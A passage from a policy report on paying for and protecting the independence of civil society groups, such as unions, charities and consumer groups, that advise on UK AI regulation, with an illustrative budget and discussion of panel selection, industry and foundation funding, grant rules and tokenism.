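There is no sign that, by December 2026, the British government had created the kind of fund Recommendation 11 describes. The £10 million it announced in 2024 was for regulators. The AI Security Institute's grants pay for research, some of which a charity might carry out, but they do not pay for consumer groups and union branches to deal with regulators year after year. The 2026 Budget gave £500 million to AI testing, cyber defence and protecting public services. Voluntary sector bodies were disappointed by its lack of direct help for charities in general (Civil Society, *Sector bodies express disappointment at budget’s lack of support for charities*, 2026).

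The government has set up comparable funds for other subjects. DCMS, its culture department, awarded a partnership chaired by the British Red Cross and NAVCA up to £2.76 million between April 2022 and March 2026, or about £690,000 a year. The money was meant to improve how the voluntary sector helps prepare for emergencies. Voluntary groups know, for example, which residents may need help when a flood cuts off the power. They could contribute similar knowledge to plans for an AI failure in hospitals or the benefits system.

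Gambling companies pay for a more recent fund through a statutory levy, according to *Preventing gambling harms* by OHID, an office of the health department. OHID manages the fund, which gives grants to voluntary organisations to prevent gambling harm, according to its *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026). One of the fund's aims is to make the voluntary sector better able to carry out projects, which resembles part of Recommendation 11. But the fund pays charities mainly to prevent harm among the public, not to question the gambling regulator.

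These examples show that the government knows how to select charities, pay them and check how they spend the money, but it has not chosen to do this for participation in AI regulation.

### What a channel might cost

The Ada Lovelace Institute gave no figure, so the budget below is only illustrative. It covers 12 national organisations, such as unions, consumer groups, advice charities and groups for disabled people, with a regular role in the work of the AI Security Institute and the regulators.

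The budget assumes that each organisation provides 40 days of a policy officer's time a year. That might mean 12 days of meetings, 12 of reading, 10 of talking to members or clients and six of writing. A policy officer on £42,000 might cost £50,400 with pension and employer's taxes at an assumed 20%. Adding a quarter for rent, equipment and management brings this to £63,000, or £300 a day over 210 working days.

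| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations' time | 12 organisations, 40 days each at £300 | £144,000 |
| Travel and consulting members | £3,000 for each organisation | £36,000 |
| Shared technical adviser | Salary of £90,000, with the same additions | £135,000 |
| Coordinator | Half of a £63,000 post | £31,500 |
| **Total** | | **£346,500** |

Over three years, this would cost £1.04 million, or about 1% of the Taskforce's original £100 million. The three-year total is a fairer comparison than a single year's cost because the £100 million was not an annual budget. Adding 20 local grants of £10,000 a year, to cover part of Recommendation 11, would raise the total to £1.64 million.

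The result depends mostly on how much time the organisations need. Forty days a year is less than one day a week, which may be enough to comment on a regulator's plans but not to collect evidence from hundreds of workers. At the same daily rate, the Health and Wellbeing Alliance's grants of £80,000 to £97,000 would pay for 267 to 323 days, more than a full-time post. If each of the 12 organisations received the Alliance's top grant instead of funding for 40 days, the whole channel would cost nearly £1.4 million a year, which is still less than the Alliance's own budget.

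Cutting the technical adviser would save 39% of the smaller budget, but none of the 12 could easily hire one alone. Sharing one would cost them the equivalent of £11,250 each. The adviser could explain to a disability charity why a hiring system's high average accuracy might hide poor results for people with speech impairments, and help it write the question the supplier would find hardest to avoid. Without an adviser, the charity would often have to rely on the supplier's explanation.

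## Choosing the organisations and keeping them independent

Far more organisations want to influence AI policy than any panel could seat, so whoever chooses the members can shape the advice without telling anyone what to say. Suppose 60 organisations apply for 12 places on a panel about AI at work, and 20 of them want to ban hiring software until independent experts have tested it. A minister who dislikes the idea could pick all 12 from the other 40, with a good mix of regions, causes and sizes, and then truthfully announce that a diverse panel had rejected a ban.

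### Four ways to fill the seats

Ministers can appoint the members themselves, as the British government did with the Civil Society Council. The Council oversees the Civil Society Covenant, a 2025 agreement on how the government and civil society should treat each other. The government's fact sheet *The Civil Society Covenant* (2026) describes the members as "leading voices" from the sector. Appointment is quick, and ministers are probably more willing to listen to people they chose.

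But they tend to choose people they already know. Fadi Itani, who runs the Muslim Charities Forum and helped to draft the Covenant, complained in *Government must consult across civil society to deliver the change promised* that the Council did not adequately reflect the diversity of the sector or the population. He added that no Muslim-led organisation had attended a Downing Street roundtable on the war in Iran, although higher energy costs had hit poor Muslim households particularly hard. His forum would benefit from wider invitations, but he also praised the government for consulting it on other subjects, so his complaint was not just resentment at being left out.

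An open competition gives unknown organisations a chance, but the scores partly measure how well they write bids. In January 2026 the culture department, DCMS, invited bids to run an £11.6 million fund for partnerships between charities and local councils. The highest-scoring bid came from Locality, a national network of community organisations, whose partners included the think tank Demos, according to Civil Society's *Locality UK chosen to deliver £11.6m covenant fund* (2026). Locality may well have been the best choice to run a fund, but a group of care workers with no office would struggle to win a seat on an AI panel this way.

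Competitions also take up the time of unsuccessful applicants. Nearly 3,000 American organisations applied to a fund set up by the OpenAI Foundation, and 208 received grants in the first round, according to Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits*. If each unsuccessful applicant spent 20 hours on its application, the total would be about 56,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

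Umbrella bodies can choose the members instead. Every member country sends a workers' delegate to the annual conference of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, and its government must agree the choice with the country's most representative unions. Deciding which unions qualify is difficult. In 1921 the Dutch government chose a delegate backed by three union federations, and a fourth, the largest in the country, objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1922 that the government had acted properly, because the three together had more members than the fourth.

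Nomination also favours groups that belong to the umbrella body. The App Drivers and Couriers Union did not belong to the TUC when it helped drivers challenge Uber's automated decisions in the Dutch courts. A panel that took its worker members only from the TUC could have missed one of the unions that knew most about the subject.

A government can also reserve seats for particular interests. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* notes that patient representatives vote on committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. A reserved seat guarantees that a patient is present, but that person may have to speak for patients who want different things. Someone with no other treatment left might accept a risky drug that a person with a milder illness would refuse. The list of interests can also go out of date. A government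 drawing up an AI panel in 2023 would probably not have reserved a seat for people who use AI companions.

Combining these methods would avoid some of these problems. The government could reserve seats for workers, consumers, disabled people and benefit claimants, and let organisations in each field nominate candidates. A selection panel without ministers could then choose among them and publish its reasons. Two or three places could be kept for open applications, so that a new group with no umbrella body could be chosen. This would take longer than a minister's letter, perhaps by several months, and somebody would still have to appoint the selection panel.

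### Company money

An organisation's funders may affect what it does once it has a seat. The Ada Lovelace Institute's warning about company-funded groups matters most when officials don't know about the funding, because they may then count a company and the charity it funds as separate voices.

In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) looked for this pattern in American rule-making by comparing grants from companies' charitable foundations with the comments that companies and non-profits sent to federal agencies between 2003 and 2016. Receiving a grant of at least $5,000 made a non-profit 76% more likely to comment within a year on a rule that the donor had also commented on, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, a business school. The non-profits' comments also tended to resemble their donors'. Bertrand and colleagues found that the agency's discussion of the final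 rule was closer to what a company had written when the company's recent grantees had commented too.

The 76% is a relative increase, so if one non-profit in 100 would have commented without a grant, grants would raise that to fewer than two. The researchers allowed for the frequent overlap between companies' and charities' interests, but some grants may still have helped charities to say what they already believed. That is less troubling than buying an opinion, but officials would still hear more from the charities that agreed with companies. The same doubt arises in health. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* cites four studies in which patient groups with industry funding generally supported their sponsors' interests, but adds that companies are more likely to fund groups that already share their priorities.

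Technology companies fund many of the experts governments invite to discuss AI. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla reported that, at four leading universities, more than half of the AI academics whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

A dispute at New America, a Washington think tank, shows how hard it can be to prove that such money has an effect. In 2017 New America parted with a team that campaigned against monopolies. The team's leader, Barry Lynn, had recently praised a European fine on Google, one of the think tank's donors. Lynn blamed Google's influence. New America denied this and said he had not been open with his colleagues. Whoever was right, researchers at other think tanks with the same donor had a reason to be more careful.

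AI developers now have their own large charitable funds. In September 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, launched a $50 million fund for community organisations in the United States. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the first 208 grants totalled $40.5 million, an average of about $195,000 each. Its *Committing to communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 2026, with applications open until 15 July.

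The OpenAI Foundation's first grants were unrestricted, which protects recipients' independence better than a grant for a project the donor has chosen. But an organisation that hoped for more money in 2026 had a reason not to embarrass OpenAI. Much of the foundation's wealth, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts at roughly $130 billion, comes from its 26% stake in OpenAI's business, so a regulation that made the company less valuable would make the foundation poorer. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition critical of OpenAI, asked whether the foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". There is no sign that the grants have silenced anyone, and many recipients might never have commented on AI regulation even without them.

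### Foundations and the choice of risks

Most charitable foundations have no product to protect, but a few pay for a large share of the work on AI policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute depends heavily on the Nuffield Foundation, which set it up in 2018. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has long been the largest funder of work on extreme risks. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

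This concentration affected the guest list at Bletchley. Open Philanthropy attended and had given grants to at least three of the other six AI safety bodies on the list: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Even if the organisers chose each body for its expertise, several guests shared a donor. Open Philanthropy had paid for expertise that governments lacked, and the AI Security Institute's warning in November 2026 suggests that the subject Open Philanthropy chose was important. But unions and advice charities had no donor of similar size to pay for specialists in hiring software.

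Foundations therefore influence which subjects an organisation works on, and probably have less influence on what it says about them. A charity with a grant for a biosecurity expert but no funding for an expert on welfare software will send someone to the meetings on biosecurity, even if nobody told it to ignore benefit claimants.

Some foundations have tried to broaden the subjects they fund. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, an initiative covering work, education, democracy and other subjects. British groups may see little of that money, and many funders avoid paying for campaigning altogether. *Hope in collaboration* (2026), a report by the Sheila McKechnie Foundation, a charity that supports campaigners, quotes one campaigner's complaint that trusts and foundations "only seem to want to fund activities".

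### Government grants and the freedom to criticise

In 2016 the British government planned to stop organisations from using grants to influence Parliament, the government or political parties. The clause, reproduced in Local Government Lawyer's *Cabinet Office issues guidance on 'anti-lobbying' clause and grant agreements*, was broad enough to cover a charity's reply to a consultation. After charities protested, ministers replaced it with standards that protected the sector's role in giving evidence, according to UK Fundraising's *New grant making standards to replace proposed anti-lobbying clause*. Charities still had little power to refuse the terms of a particular grant, which was one reason ACEVO (2019), which represents charity leaders, gave for opposing restrictions on advocacy.

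The UK government's current rules, in its *Guidance for General Grants* (2025), still bar "paid for lobbying" with grant money unless it is directly relevant to the grant's aims. Recipients can use the money to give evidence to a parliamentary committee or answer a consultation on the grant's subject. For example, an advice charity with a grant to study how claimants use a government chatbot could spend some of it on answering a consultation about chatbots, but not on asking its supporters to answer too, unless the grant agreement allowed it. Officials could pay for honest advice on AI under these rules, as long as they made that advice a purpose of the grant.

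The charity can generally spend its other income as it likes, but the guidance makes an exception for activity that "could cause reputational damage to the Government". An accurate report that the chatbot had misinformed 10,000 claimants would probably cause such damage.

This exception is hard to reconcile with the UK government's *Civil Society Covenant*, launched in July 2025. In it, ministers promised to respect organisations' freedom to campaign and hold the government to account, and not to exclude them from policy discussions or funding for disagreeing with government policies. In return, organisations should be open about the money they receive. The Covenant covers trade unions as well as charities, and it applies to government departments and their agencies. A union could therefore cite it if the AI Security Institute stopped inviting it to meetings after it had criticised ministers.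 The union would have less to rely on if officials excluded it from talks on an AI treaty, because the Covenant does not apply to the government's prerogative powers, which include making treaties.

The Covenant has no legal force. According to Civil Society, the Cabinet Office has set up a mailbox for complaints about grant terms that conflict with the Covenant, and has promised to follow up each one with the department concerned. This process may fix a badly drafted clause, but it leaves the government judging its own conduct.

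An earlier agreement, the Compact, declined once ministers lost interest. Preston (2025), in *The Compact is dead, long live the Civil Society Covenant*, recalls that it fizzled out after 2014, when a new minister told charities to "stick to their knitting". He also reports that the government had no plans to change several laws that charities say discourage campaigning. In *The Civil Society Covenant* (2025), Bond, a network of British charities that work abroad, welcomed the Covenant's promise to protect peaceful protest but thought it was at odds with what was happening.

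The government listed self-censorship by civil society organisations as a warning sign when it launched the Covenant. The Sheila McKechnie Foundation's *SMK Campaigner Survey 2025/26* (2026) suggests self-censorship was common a few months later. Of 166 campaigners who replied in November and December 2025, 49.4% felt free to say and do anything the law permitted. About 30% worried about politicians' reactions and 21% about their funders'. Only 30% had heard of the Covenant. These campaigners chose to reply and worked on many causes, so the figures may not apply to groups that work on AI.

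Their comments help explain the fear. One said a fall in other grants had made their organisation more dependent on public money, and that "we are aware of what raising our voice against government policy means". Another thought some groups were so pleased to be on better terms with the government that they had become slower to criticise it. Even an unpaid seat on an AI panel could have that effect.

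Relations with the government had improved by November 2026, according to Kate Lee, who runs the charity umbrella body NCVO and chairs the Civil Society Council. She said the sector was "beginning to be listened to again", but warned that charities could not take their ability to speak out for granted (Civil Society, *Sector ‘cannot take for granted’ relationship with current government, says NCVO chief*).

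### Testing the safeguards

Disclosure rules can easily fail to reveal relevant funding. NICE, which advises the NHS in England on which treatments to offer, asks patient organisations about their interests. *Financial interests of patient organisations contributing to technology assessment* (Mandeville, Barker and colleagues, 2019) found that on 92 of the 117 occasions (79%) when such organisations contributed to NICE's decisions in 2015 and 2016, the organisation had a financial interest connected with the treatment, such as money from its manufacturer or a competitor. The committees knew about only 30 of 144 interests. NICE's policy did not require organisations to declare 71 of the other 114, so they could follow the rules and still leave the committee uninformed.

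*How are patient inputs considered in HTA?*, a later study of 15 appraisals of treatments for very rare diseases, found that the problem persisted. Patient organisations reported links with the manufacturer in eight appraisals. In five, NICE had asked about links with tobacco companies but not about industry funding. It was also unclear what NICE did with the answers.

An AI panel's form would have to ask about funding from AI developers, companies that use AI, and the charitable foundations of either, and about each donor's share of the organisation's income. A £50,000 gift is 5% of a charity's income if it receives £1 million a year, but 50% if it receives £100,000. The panel would also need a rule for acting on the answers, such as barring members from advising on the products of any company that provides more than 10% of their organisation's income.

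Disclosure can also expose a company's critics. In 2025, during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it and asked about their funding. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing them. This was a fair question about a rival, but private donors who fear legal trouble may stop giving. A panel could reduce that risk by naming only large donors.

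A cap on company funding would go further, but it could hit small organisations hardest. If no company could provide more than 20% of an organisation's income, a £30,000 grant would disqualify a charity with an income of £100,000, while a £2 million grant would not disqualify one with an income of £20 million. Five AI companies could also give 15% each and provide three-quarters of a group's income without breaking the limit, so the cap would have to apply to the industry's combined funding. It would make sense for panel members, who have continuing influence, but applying it to everyone who submits evidence would shut out useful information.

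Government money can create the same dependence. If a charity with an income of £100,000 a year received another £80,000 to take part in AI regulation, 44% of its income would come from the officials it was supposed to challenge.

In a pooled fund, donors pay into one fund and a separate board decides who receives grants, so no donor can easily punish a particular organisation. The European AI & Society Fund works roughly like this, with money from a number of foundations. Britain's fund for local partnerships is less independent of government, because DCMS will help Locality choose the 15 areas that benefit. A pooled fund doesn't protect recipients from opinions that all the donors share. Its board also needs members who are independent of both ministers and companies.

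Single fixed terms deal with a different pressure, the wish to be reappointed. If 12 members each served one four-year term, with three leaving every year, none would need to please a minister to keep their seat. The panel would lose people just as they had learned how the officials worked, but nine experienced members would remain. The rule would do little to protect members' independence if a minister could remove them early without giving reasons.

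Giving panel members a right to publish their dissent would cost almost nothing. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, and those who lose the vote explain why they disagreed. If an AI panel did the same, the government couldn't claim unanimous support for a policy that four of the 12 members had opposed. A member whose organisation relied on a government grant might still keep quiet, so this right works best alongside independent funding.

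### Telling tokenism from influence

An independent panel can still have no effect. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American expert on citizen participation, ranked its forms on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She used the term "tokenism" for informing people, consulting them and giving a few of them seats without power. The Financial Conduct Authority's consumer panel is tokenism by her standard, because the regulator can reject all of the panel's recommendations.

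Critics object that such arrangements make a decision look fairer than it was. Officials can say they consulted a union even if they had already made up their minds. The Open University's *All Power to the People*, a critique of the Covenant, argues that "collaboration without power-sharing is co-option". Research on AI gives this objection some support. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 academic articles on software projects that had involved outsiders. Most of the projects gave the outsiders no power over the main aims.

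Advisers can change a decision without having a vote. *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare* describes interviews with people who reviewed cancer drugs in Canada. The reviewers valued submissions from patient groups that told them something they could not learn elsewhere, such as how patients weighed a drug's benefits against its drawbacks. They were less receptive to submissions that relied on emotional appeals. The patient groups were unsure whether they had made any difference. Because a group can have influence without knowing it, officials have a good reason to reply in writing.

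The timing of a consultation is one of the more reliable signs of how much influence a group can have. Kate Lee told an event in October 2026 that involving civil society early was "absolutely crucial" but did not always happen (Civil Society, 2026). If a department first consults a disability group after signing a contract for an AI system, the group can at most improve the instructions.

Comparing the decision with the draft the advisers saw also helps to show their influence. If a panel makes 20 recommendations in a year and the government says it has accepted 15, but 12 of those were already in its plans, the panel changed three things at most. Even if the panel changed nothing, that wouldn't prove tokenism, because the plans may have been sound or the panel's ideas poor, but officials should then be able to explain what was wrong with each idea. The most convincing evidence of influence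 would be a decision that was difficult for the government, such as delaying a system that ministers had promised to launch.

How the government treats critics is another useful sign of whether organisations are independent. If a union publishes a damaging report and officials still send it the next draft, its place probably doesn't depend on agreeing with the government. If officials stop inviting it, the remaining members will learn to be careful about what they criticise.

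An organisation can protect itself by setting conditions before it joins. A union might agree to serve for a year if it could see drafts and publish its disagreements. It might also promise to leave publicly if officials broke the agreement. That threat would be weak if ministers could give the seat to a more agreeable group, so several organisations would do better to set the same conditions together. In the Sheila McKechnie Foundation's survey, 93% of campaigners wanted to work more closely with other organisations, and the obstacle they mentioned most often was lack of time.
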